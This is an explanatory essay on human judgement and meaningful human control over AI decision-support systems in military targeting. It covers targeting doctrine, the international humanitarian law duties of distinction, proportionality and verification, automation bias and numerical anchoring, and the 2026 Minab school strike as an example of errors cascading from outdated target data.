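# Human judgement in military AI decision support: what meaningful human control requires in practice

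## AI decision support, targeting and the idea of meaningful human control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, identify possible targets and compare ways of attacking them. In most of these uses, an officer still reads the software's output and makes the formal decision to approve or refuse a strike. How much judgement the officer exercises depends on how well they understand the case, how much time they have, and whether they can refuse in practice. Diplomats, lawyers and soldiers debate this problem as one of meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs.

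### What a decision-support system does

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to turn data into analyses, predictions or recommendations for a human decision-maker. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as typical inputs in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

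A navigation app is an everyday example of decision support. It combines maps with position data from other phones, predicts journey times and recommends a route, while the driver controls the car. A driver who knows that a bridge is closed can ignore the recommendation, but one in an unfamiliar city has little basis for questioning it.

In targeting, a similar arrangement can produce a list of people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes software that compares data on a person's habits with data on people whom analysts already suspect, and marks the person as a potential target if the patterns correlate. Analysts, and eventually a commander, must then judge how much weight to give the correlation.

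Many outputs are less directly connected to an attack than that. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses with separate problems. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, gave one reason to separate them at a panel summarised in Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023). When software detects objects in satellite images, the finding still has to pass people who can catch a mistake, whereas an action proposed by software goes through far less human checking.

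Computerised decision aids are much older than today's AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and anyone with the formula can check it. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many reported cases the software seems to have reduced that role.

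### Autonomous weapons, and how the line blurs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun compared autonomous weapons with AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) across a simplified targeting process with four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during execution. AI-DSS can contribute in every phase, although they think its direct use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

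Errors in the two kinds of system also lead to harm differently. An autonomous weapon that classes a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons have therefore concentrated on limiting target types, area and duration in advance, and on enabling a supervisor to intervene. With decision support, the safeguard is the user, who must be able to challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

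An officer who approves every recommendation provides no such safeguard, and the software then in effect selects the targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as using an AI-DSS as a de facto autonomous weapon. They attribute the danger to speed and to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability or other evidence warrants.

A single machine can fall into either category. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without waiting for a person to decide. For Blanchard and Bruun, the category depends on the mode, the rules in force and the command arrangements. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher on the panel that Woodcock reported, instead classed software as a decision-making system if it can connect its data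 processing to the use of force, whether or not a human is in the loop. By that test, a Patriot battery would be a decision-making system in both modes. Her test is easier to apply from the outside, but it gives less information about what the person at the console is doing.

The best-known disputed case is Habsora ("Gospel"), which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets from pooled intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun note that a human formally authorises each strike but that, according to press accounts, the arrangement favours rapid recommendation and leaves little to slow the move from recommendation to attack. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes Israeli procedure differently. It says that AI systems are used only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage and that later stages include corroboration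 and review by legal advisers. In both accounts a human approves the strike, but they differ on how much checking comes first. A written procedure cannot settle that difference because it does not show how carefully people followed the steps.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps a force follows to set aims, develop and approve targets, strike them and assess the result. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) describes the six phases that US forces use jointly. The table shows where AI outputs can enter each phase, based on uses that Blanchard and Bruun report or expect.

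| Phase | What people do | Where AI outputs can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and intent | The commander sets the aims that attacks must serve | Indirectly, through wargames and forecasts |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Analysts build a case for each target; others vet, validate and rank it | Flags, nominations and rankings from intelligence data |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to the effect they want | Weapon options; estimates of damage and civilian harm |
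| 4. Decision and force assignment | The joint force commander approves the target list, in whole or in part; staff assign forces | Through the list itself, which earlier outputs may have shaped |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units check the target data; whoever holds authority to engage orders or carries out the attack | Tracking, location alerts, suggestions of available weapons |
| 6. Assessment | Staff judge what the attack achieved and whether to strike again | Damage estimates |

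Most of the scrutiny happens in phase 2. Intelligence specialists vet a proposed target by verifying the information behind it. Staff validate it by asking whether it still matters to the enemy's operations and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. Some candidates go on a restricted list or a no-strike list. The rest go on a ranked list for the joint force commander, who commands all the services in an operation.

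The commander's approval in phase 4 is the most visible human decision in the cycle, but it depends on many smaller ones. Blanchard and Bruun point out that software that ranks targets influences which of them people look at, so a commander can deliberate carefully over a list and never learn what was left off it. Execution raises a different difficulty. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert its operators when a person the force has already chosen as a target reaches a given place. The alert gives them a place and a time, but someone still has to find out who else is in the building.

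### Planned and short-notice targets

The time available for these checks depends on when planners learn of the target. Deliberate targeting covers targets known early enough to include in the air tasking order, a schedule of missions that normally spans 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force allows 72 to 96 hours to prepare each order and has about five orders at different stages at any time. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge too late for the schedule and planned targets whose situation has changed. These terms are widely shared. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009), for example, replaced "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic" to match allied usage.

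The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. Planners can schedule an attack on most mobile targets, and a building may become a target only when a particular person walks into it.

Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect a possible target, other sensors confirm its identity and position, and staff keep it under observation. In the "target" step, officers check the case against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the damage to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. This can be the longest step because it includes the validation that a planned target receives over days. Staff may have to finish the whole process within minutes, so they run steps in parallel where they can.

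Authority also moves down the chain of command. Under US doctrine, authority to approve an engagement should rest with whichever command post has the best information about the situation, and the air commander may delegate it to the officer running current operations. The steps are essentially the same as for a planned target, but a different person takes them and has less time. An AI-DSS that works acceptably when people have three days for checking may not do so when they have three minutes.

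### What the law requires, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The duty to take precautions in attack requires doing what is feasible to verify a target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties in detail, and their core also binds states that are not party to it, such as the United States and Israel, as customary law.

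Suppose an AI-DSS flags a warehouse as a probable rocket store. Distinction depends on whether the building serves a military purpose, and proportionality on who lives nearby and what destroying the rockets would achieve. Precautions might include checking with another sensor, using a smaller warhead, or waiting until the street is empty. The duty to take precautions continues after approval, since Article 57 of the Protocol requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

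These duties fall on people. The ICRC holds that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they "plan, decide upon or execute", and that they remain accountable for the result. That wording covers the commander who approves a strike, the planner who builds it around a flawed output, and the pilot who sees children at the target.

None of this forbids software. Some armed forces already compute estimates of civilian casualties, which commanders treat as one source among several, and the ICRC accepts that careful use of AI-DSS may help to protect civilians. It objects to a person acting as a "human rubber stamp" by launching an attack on a system's output without considering the other information reasonably available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that decision support can degrade the judgement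 on which legal compliance depends. The two organisations agree on the legal standard, but it is still unclear how often people meet it when a machine has supplied the answer first, and treaty texts cannot resolve that.

### From control over weapons to judgement about recommendations

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision on legal review of new weapons, called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of UK policy, made the ban part of a broader argument for an obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that to be "meaningful", control must amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs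 them to.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use without an agreed definition. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed that many speakers had dropped the words "individual attacks" from the phrase, which left it unclear whether people were to control a weapon, certain of its functions or each use of it. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes were more specific in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, which set out requirements for the technology, the user's information, the chance to act in time, and accountability. Theirs is one of several competing accounts of what makes control meaningful.

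US policy refers to human judgement rather than control. A 2012 Pentagon directive, reissued in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". US officials have argued that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that "control" wrongly suggests a person must operate the weapon manually. On their view, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then runs by itself. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a standard with no minimum is hard to breach. Britain's 2022 policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners quoted in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed its recognition of a limit but complained that it lacked detail. Such wording reflects the idea of context-appropriate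 human judgement, in which the kind and amount of human involvement needed depend on the task, the setting and the stakes.

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) uses a series of international declarations to show that states now broadly accept the need for some human control. They have not settled how much is needed, and Bode argues that military practice has been setting the working standard since the 1960s. Operators of automated air defences often have only a couple of seconds to authorise an engagement, and states that accept such arrangements lower that standard without announcing it.

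Decision support came late to this debate. UN talks in Geneva dealt with weapons, the last stage of the targeting process, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think this focus overshadowed uses of AI that may matter more. Reports from Ukraine and Gaza changed the priorities. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, but no multilateral forum was dedicated to AI-DSS as of June 2025, according to Blanchard and Bruun.

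Experts disagree about whether the term "meaningful human control" suits AI decision support. On the 2023 panel that Woodcock summarised, Neil Davison of the ICRC defended the focus on human control and agency because it ties the debate to the legal and ethical responsibilities of the people who fight. Klonowska replied that "control" implies a person who judges independently of the machine, when in practice nobody can separate the influence of one from that of the other. The word also invites a yes-or-no answer, but a user with five hours to examine a recommendation is in a different position from a user with one hour, even if both press the same button at the end.

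## Which judgements must stay human, and what makes them real

Under IHL, people must make certain decisions themselves, whatever tools they use. The ICRC calls these legal determinations. Before an attack, someone must determine whether a building is a military objective, whether a person is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. People must also decide whether to detain someone and for how long. Machines may carry out technical tasks in the process, but the ICRC says their outputs "can inform but must not displace" the legal determination. In a later paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) adds that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement".

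The difference between informing a commander's judgement and displacing it looks clear in simple cases. Software might report that heavy lorries visited a warehouse on nine nights out of ten. The commander can use that fact when deciding whether the warehouse is a military objective. If the software instead labels the warehouse "valid target", it supplies the conclusion the commander was supposed to reach.

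Many outputs fall between the two. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that an output can affect how commanders classify people even if it assigns no legal status. Greipl's example is software that tracks gait or behaviour from a distance to identify possible threats. "Threat" is not a legal status under IHL, but a commander who sees the word beside a moving figure is more likely to treat that figure as a fighter. If the training data contained few people with disabilities, the software may flag a civilian who walks differently or uses a walking aid. The commander is unlikely to notice the mistake when the label matches what they already expected. Removing legal terms from the screen is therefore not enough to keep the legal decision with the commander, which depends on what the commander is able to do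 with the output.

### When approval counts as a judgement

A commander who approves a strike accepts that the target is military, that the precautions are sufficient and that the harm is not excessive. Accepting these points based on a system's recommendation is a judgement only if the commander could have reached a different answer for good reasons. To do so, the commander must understand what the system's output means, have some other evidence, have time to compare the two, and be able to refuse. Most accounts also require the commander to be responsible for the result.

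We can see what each condition contributes by removing it and keeping the others. The example is the warehouse from the previous section, which an AI-DSS has flagged as a probable rocket store, now with a score of 0.87.

A commander may have aerial photographs, an hour and full authority, but not know what the software's score of 0.87 for a building means. It could be the probability that the building holds rockets, or it could measure how closely the building resembles earlier rocket stores. If it measures resemblance, a district of similar warehouses would produce many high scores. A commander who also doesn't know whether the software computed the score from the same photographs may count one piece of evidence twice. They can still study the photographs carefully, but they cannot say what the score adds.

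How much a commander needs to understand about a system is disputed. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand the causal link between a system's inputs and outputs, and the weight it gives to different data. That may never be possible with large machine-learning models. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people with well-trained judgement can use an opaque system responsibly if they have a sufficient minimum knowledge of how it works. For the warehouse, that minimum would presumably include what the score measures and when it tends to be wrong. This standard seems more workable, though it depends on somebody having found out beforehand when the system fails.

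A commander who has a full explanation of the score and an hour to think, but no photographs, has nothing to check the recommendation against, and so has no more reason to reject it than to accept it. Wood and Rebera describe a security service whose object-recognition software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A reviewer watches the video, sees no weapon, and stops the error there. Without the video, the reviewer would have had no way to catch it. The ICRC accordingly rules out using an AI-DSS output as the sole basis for a legal assessment. Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, says cross-checking also keeps users from losing the skill of assessing evidence themselves.

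If the commander has one minute instead of an hour, nobody can study the available photographs, so less time also means less usable evidence. Human Rights Watch adds that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

After examining the evidence, the commander also needs the power to refuse. If the photographs show sacks of grain where the rockets should be, but the commander cannot stop the strike, the commander has formed an opinion and decided nothing. Formal authority to refuse is not enough, because using it may bring blame. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes an asymmetry. A person who overrides the system can expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, whereas a person who follows a bad recommendation can point to the software.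 Under those incentives, a commander may hold the power to refuse for years without using it.

Responsibility differs from the other conditions because a commander can reach a judgement without it. A commander who has the understanding, evidence, time and authority, but knows that nobody will ever ask about the strike, can still weigh the case and perhaps judge it well. Responsibility gives the commander a reason to take care, and means that someone must answer to the people harmed.

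In the more worrying arrangement, the person keeps only the responsibility. They appear to be in control but have limited influence on the outcome, and others still identify them as the one who made the moral decision. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this.

Bode uses the term "nominal human control" for approval by people who seem to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to perform them. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, sees a related mistake in the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to supply its language models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar grants that this limit may have ethical value, but objects that it seems to make the mere presence of an authorising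 human the central safeguard.

Meeting all the conditions gives a commander the opportunity to judge, but a commander with evidence, time and authority may still defer to the machine because of automation bias.

### Extended meaningful human control

Amoroso and colleagues draw three roles for people from the debate about autonomous weapons: to catch the machine's failures, to be answerable for the result, and to act as a moral agent in the use of force. They consider the first, which they call the fail-safe role, the most important for decision support. They argue that it is needed even though a person always takes the final decision, because a person who cannot check or object, due to time pressure, overload or incentives from above, will let the failure through.

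Their best argument for a human check is that people and machines tend to fail on different cases, so the check can be worth having even where the machine is more accurate on average. High accuracy in tests is a statistical result, and it does not establish whether the system is right about the warehouse on the screen today. Researchers who craft inputs to fool AI models have also found errors that people would easily avoid.

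Amoroso and colleagues derive from this a requirement for decision support, modelled on one that the ICRC proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021. For weapons, people must be able to assess whether the system will engage only legitimate military targets, and to intervene if necessary. With decision support, the main danger is that the software distorts the user's picture of the situation, so the "extended" requirement is mostly about knowledge. Decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's perceptual inferences are true, form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its information and advice. To support this, Amoroso and colleagues propose designs that slow users down at high-stakes points, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that encourages scepticism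 towards the system. They would like a treaty to codify these measures and regard national military manuals as second best.

An analyst who meets this requirement by checking the truth of every inference loses much of the speed for which the force bought the software. Amoroso and colleagues accept this and give the example of nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between launch and impact. AI might detect a launch sooner, but people would then have to verify the alarm, which could use up the minutes gained. A force in the middle of a war would probably not give up the time gained to verify each of a hundred conventional targets. Amoroso and colleagues argue that existing legal rules already require people to resist the pressure for speed, but they do not offer a faster way of checking.

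### Distributed agency

Amoroso and colleagues treat the person and the system's output as separate, with good conditions enabling the person to judge the output. In a 2025 policy brief, Bode questions whether the two are so separate. Bode prefers to speak of human agency, the ability to make choices and act, because debates about "control" have assumed that influence runs only from the person to the machine.

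In the warehouse case, a developer sets the score above which buildings appear on the map. An analyst reviews those buildings and passes some on, and a commander approves one. No single choice explains why the force attacked that warehouse. Bode describes the agency in such cases as distributed. The idea comes partly from actor-network theory, a school of social science that treats both people and objects as participants in a process. On this view, agency arises in the interaction between people and machines, and practices vary in how much they leave to human choice.

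Bode's most practical argument is against dividing work according to what people do best and what machines do best. Engineers have listed these respective strengths for decades, and British military thinking about human-machine teams follows the same principle. Handing a task to a machine changes the human's job and creates new weaknesses, but the lists are drawn up as if everything else stayed the same. A person who used to search images now has to watch for rare mistakes by the software that searches them, and people are notoriously bad at staying vigilant.

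The account still requires a capable human. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, writes that people need to retain the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects in context, to make decisions, and to act on them in a way that ensures responsibility. Amoroso and colleagues want something similar. Someone who follows them would look for problems in the conditions under which the commander reviewed the recommendation. Someone who follows Bode would also examine the developer's threshold and how the systems feed one another, and would expect the answer to vary by task. Bode thinks a heavy machine contribution is probably less worrying in data processing than in nominating targets, and advises armed forces to map their practices along the spectrum before deciding which to accept.

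Writing for military professionals, Pfaff (2026) presents similar ideas in *Fighting with Data*, and argues that AI redistributes cognition across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. Pfaff would evaluate the whole arrangement by how well it fits the operational environment, meaning whether it makes the battlespace more intelligible, supports sound reasoning under uncertainty, and improves decisions through feedback. These are tests of military performance, and an arrangement could pass them even if it was unclear who had judged an attack lawful.

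The main objection to distributed agency is that international law requires a human being who can be held responsible, and a commander might argue that a decision which emerged from a network was never theirs. Bode concedes that distributed agency reinforces existing worries about gaps in responsibility. Wood (2026), writing about autonomous weapons and without Rebera, makes the more basic objection that machines execute processes, and that it is a philosophical error to talk of their decisions or actions.

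This disagreement is partly about words, since Bode does not argue that software should answer for a strike instead of a person. A court can hold a commander responsible for approving an attack even when many other people and systems contributed to it. The harder case is a commander whose contribution was negligible because the force had arranged the work that way. Distributed agency describes this situation well, but it does not by itself identify who should answer for it. The people who designed the arrangement seem better candidates than the commander alone.

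### Too vague, or too strict

Wood also complains that Article 36 introduced the concept of meaningful human control without saying much about what such control would look like in practice. Five years after the concept was introduced, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven still found that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory.

When campaigners were more specific, Wood thinks they demanded too much. Human Rights Watch, for instance, argued in 2016 that people should control individual attacks as well as whole operations. If that means a person must take part at the moment of each attack, no autonomous weapon can comply. Such a rule would exclude anti-missile defences and the active protection systems that shoot down incoming projectiles, which Wood considers unobjectionable. Wood calls such a requirement "a ban in disguise", but notes that some of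 its supporters also call for a ban openly.

Wood instead proposes control through limits that people set in advance. For example, an anti-tank weapon's sensors might distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or release it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out in their vehicles. Nobody supervises the weapon after launch, but the commander has narrowed what it can hit. Armies already reason this way when they lay anti-tank mines or fire missiles that need no further guidance.

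The worry about a hidden ban mostly doesn't apply to decision support, because a person approves each strike, which already meets even a strict demand for human involvement in individual attacks. For the same reason, the complaint about vagueness becomes more serious. A rule that requires only a human decision for every attack permits the rubber stamp that its supporters wanted to prevent. Prior limits are useful here too. For example, confining an AI-DSS to finding vehicles in open country might reduce the number of bad recommendations, but the commander would still have to decide whether to strike each vehicle.

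A rule that restricts how much weight a person may give to the output comes closer to a ban. Article 36 now wants rules that would stop armed forces from relying mainly on an AI system's output when they decide whom to kill. The ICRC's recommendation excludes only sole reliance. A commander who is persuaded mainly by a score and confirms it with one photograph, the only other source available, could satisfy the ICRC's wording but breach Article 36's. The stricter rule would protect better against a weak cross-check, but it would be hard to enforce because the commander may not know whether the score or the photograph did more to persuade them.

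The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The new phrase is no more specific. A better reply to the charge of vagueness is to name records that an inspector could check, such as how long a commander spent on a case, which other sources they opened, how often they refused a recommendation and what happened to them when they did. These records can't prove that anyone exercised judgement, but a unit that never opened a second source would have difficulty claiming that it had.

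### Proportionality and the reasonable commander

Distinction often depends on a fact, such as whether a warehouse holds rockets, and someone may be able to check it after the strike. Proportionality is harder, because no sensor can detect whether harm is "excessive". The commander has to compare deaths, injuries and damage with a concrete and direct military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

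Lawyers assess such decisions by the standard of the reasonable military commander. They ask what a commander with suitable training and experience, acting in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time, could have concluded. The standard is partly objective, so a sincere but absurd conclusion fails it, but it leaves room for disagreement. The ICRC's commentary on the Additional Protocols allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and refers them to common sense and good faith.

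The standard excludes hindsight. If a commander took every feasible precaution and had good reason to expect two deaths, the attack may still have been lawful even if it killed twenty people. A commander who expected twenty deaths for a trivial gain acted unlawfully even if the building turned out to be empty.

An AI-DSS affects this standard because its output becomes part of the information available to the commander. A commander who ignored a high casualty estimate would have to explain why. Over time the software could also affect what counts as reasonable, if practice sets the standard as Bode describes. If most commanders came to accept the computed figure without checking it further, a court that asked what commanders normally do might find that acceptance reasonable.

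### How an estimate becomes arithmetic

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey warns that AI-DSS may reduce proportionality assessments to numerical computation and push aside legal and ethical reasoning. Dorsey's *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War, when US forces scored the pacification of villages with metrics such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective inputs and manipulated data made the scores a poor guide to conditions on the ground.

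A later example that directly concerns proportionality is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). This was a US policy threshold for the number of civilian deaths a commander could accept in a proposed strike without higher-level approval. It varied with the operation and the type of target. Sometimes it was zero, and reports also mention a value of thirty.

The NCV threshold determined who had to decide on a strike, and IHL has no equivalent. With an NCV of ten, the local commander could decide on a strike with nine expected deaths, but one with eleven had to be referred up the chain of command. The strike with nine could still be unlawful if the target was of little value, and the one with eleven could be lawful.

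Defenders of the NCV stress that it marked when commanders had to seek higher approval and was never a legal limit. Dorsey replies that it influenced legal thinking anyway through anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to pull later judgements towards it. A commander who knows that nine deaths require no further permission may begin to regard nine as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the NCV from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey sees its influence in current operations and in allies' practice.

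Dorsey expects AI-DSS to strengthen the same effect, because they can produce figures faster and for many more targets. Commanders see the estimate before they have weighed anything, so their thinking starts from it. The estimate covers what a model can count and often leaves out secondary explosions and other indirect effects. Displacement, psychological injury and the loss of a livelihood are even harder to quantify. Once the harm has a number, planners are tempted to treat the attack as an optimisation problem that trades civilian deaths against military advantage. They may also neglect the earlier duty to take all feasible precautions. Dorsey holds that the weighing should begin only after the force has taken those precautions and some harm remains unavoidable, but a figure that appears at the outset makes the harm look like a given.

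This account of how judgement could deteriorate is plausible, but it draws on history, doctrine and general research into cognitive bias rather than a comparison of commanders working with and without an AI-DSS. The size of the effect is therefore unknown.

### One estimate, several lawful answers

In a hypothetical case, an AI-DSS estimates that attacking a drone workshop at 2 p.m. would kill four civilians in the flats next door. That estimate alone cannot determine whether the strike should go ahead.

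On Monday, forty armed drones are about to leave the workshop to attack a brigade crossing a river. No smaller weapon can reach the building in time, and a warning would let the crews escape with the drones. The commander approves the strike. A reasonable commander could conclude that four deaths are not excessive in relation to protecting the brigade.

By Friday the brigade has crossed, the drones have gone and the workshop contains broken airframes. The estimate is still four deaths. The only advantage now is that the enemy would lose some spare parts, so approval would very probably be unlawful.

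The decision is difficult on Wednesday, when half the drones are still there, part of the brigade has yet to cross, and analysts disagree about whether a strike would delay the enemy by two days or a few hours. One commander trusts the two-day forecast and approves the strike, while another reads the same file, doubts that forecast and concludes that the harm would be excessive. Both conclusions may be lawful, because a reasonable commander could have trusted or doubted the forecast.

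The second commander could also have refused without finding the harm excessive, since IHL does not oblige anyone to attack a lawful target. Wood and Rebera argue that a system may correctly identify enemy combatants whom a force can lawfully attack, but miss the ethical reasons why the force perhaps should not attack them.

Suppose an officer learns on Wednesday that the residents go to a shelter at six in the evening. If the drones will still be in the workshop then, the duty to take precautions requires the force to wait until then, and nobody has to decide whether destroying the drones justifies four deaths.

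The estimate for a two o'clock strike was the same on all three days, but the military situation changed and so, on Wednesday, did how far each commander trusted a forecast. A developer could try to add these factors by giving the drones an advantage score of 70 and each civilian death a harm score of 10. The software could then subtract the harm from the advantage and classify the strike as proportionate. But by setting those scores, the developer would have decided that forty drones were worth seven lives. That decision is the proportionality judgement, and the developer would have made it months earlier, without knowing about the river crossing.

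### Where computed estimates help

The reply to Dorsey starts from the fact that some armed forces already use computerised casualty estimates while their commanders still make the legal decision. Refusing a better estimate would not make that decision more humane, because the commander would still have to form some expectation of the harm and might guess too low. The ICRC says AI could gather public information about where civilians are in a city, recognise the emblems that mark protected sites, and help planners choose the weapon that would cause the least harm.

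Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help to prevent violations. One of Dorsey's own remedies depends on recorded estimates, because it involves comparing the harm that planners expected with the harm that investigators find after the strike, and correcting future decisions accordingly.

The disagreement is therefore about which comparisons a number can support. If a smaller warhead would also destroy the workshop but cut the expected deaths from four to one, both plans offer the same military advantage, so the planner can compare the deaths by arithmetic, provided the model has not left out some other harm. The law then requires the smaller warhead if its use is feasible. Whether the one remaining death would be excessive depends on how much destroying the workshop matters to the operation, and a blast model contains no information about that.

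## Checking the data behind a recommendation

A planner who compares two warheads for an attack on a drone workshop assumes that the building is a drone workshop. If it is really a school, both casualty estimates are wrong and the choice of warhead is irrelevant. Someone therefore has to check what the target is before anyone weighs civilian harm against military advantage.

### The duty to verify

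Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) says the customary version of the rule probably applies in every kind of armed conflict. States generally read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, so planners with weeks to prepare and satellite coverage have to do more to verify a target than a patrol under fire.

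The duty does not require certainty, so the legal question after an honest mistake is what the attackers could have checked but didn't. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a school is being used for military purposes must also presume that it is not. This presumption helps only when somebody has a doubt, and nobody will have one about a school that every record lists as a naval building.

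Most discussion of verification with AI-DSS has focused on the person who reads the output. Wolf starts earlier and divides the process into stages. People decide which kinds of person or object count as lawful targets, then choose a method for sorting candidates and the features to sort them by. A person or a system then classifies each candidate, and the force locates the target. A mistake can enter at any stage, so Wolf argues that precautions have to apply at all of them.

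Wolf's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 as possible members of armed groups. According to *+972 Magazine*, whose account is disputed, operators checked only whether each person was male. That check would catch one kind of error, but it could not distinguish a male fighter from a male civilian.

### Why a finished recommendation is hard to check

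Suppose a commander sees a naval building on a map, with coordinates, a suggested missile and an expected civilian toll of zero. Staff may have measured the coordinates last week, but the label "naval building" may come from a photograph taken thirteen years ago. The toll of zero may come from a casualty model that is based on the same old record and therefore treats the people inside as sailors. The coordinates, label and toll all look equally recent, and the toll seems to confirm the label even though both come from the same record.

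Errors cascade between systems in this way even if nothing else malfunctions. The casualty model can be excellent and the missile can hit exactly where it was aimed. The Brennan Center, a US legal policy institute, warns in a report on the military AI business that such errors can grow into failures that misidentify civilians as targets, even when people are supposed to verify each target independently.

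A second check is more useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose each check misses one in ten buildings that have changed use. Two independent checks would both miss about one in a hundred. But if both reviewers consult the same record, they will tend to miss the same buildings, and the error rate will stay close to one in ten. A third reviewer using that record would help no more than the second.

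Some US targeting data is old, and some of it sits in unconnected databases. The central target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. These details come from a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2020, Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system.

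### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Within two weeks, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so outsiders rely mainly on unnamed officials and publicly available satellite images to understand the causes.

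The school building was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and US analysts had classified it as a military naval facility. A satellite image from 2013 shows the school and the base as parts of one compound, so the classification was presumably right when analysts first made it.

Images from 2016 show that the site later changed, with a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Reuters documented that the school also had a website and had been online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). Associated Press analysts found features visible from the air that could have identified the school as a civilian site before the attack, KTNV reported.

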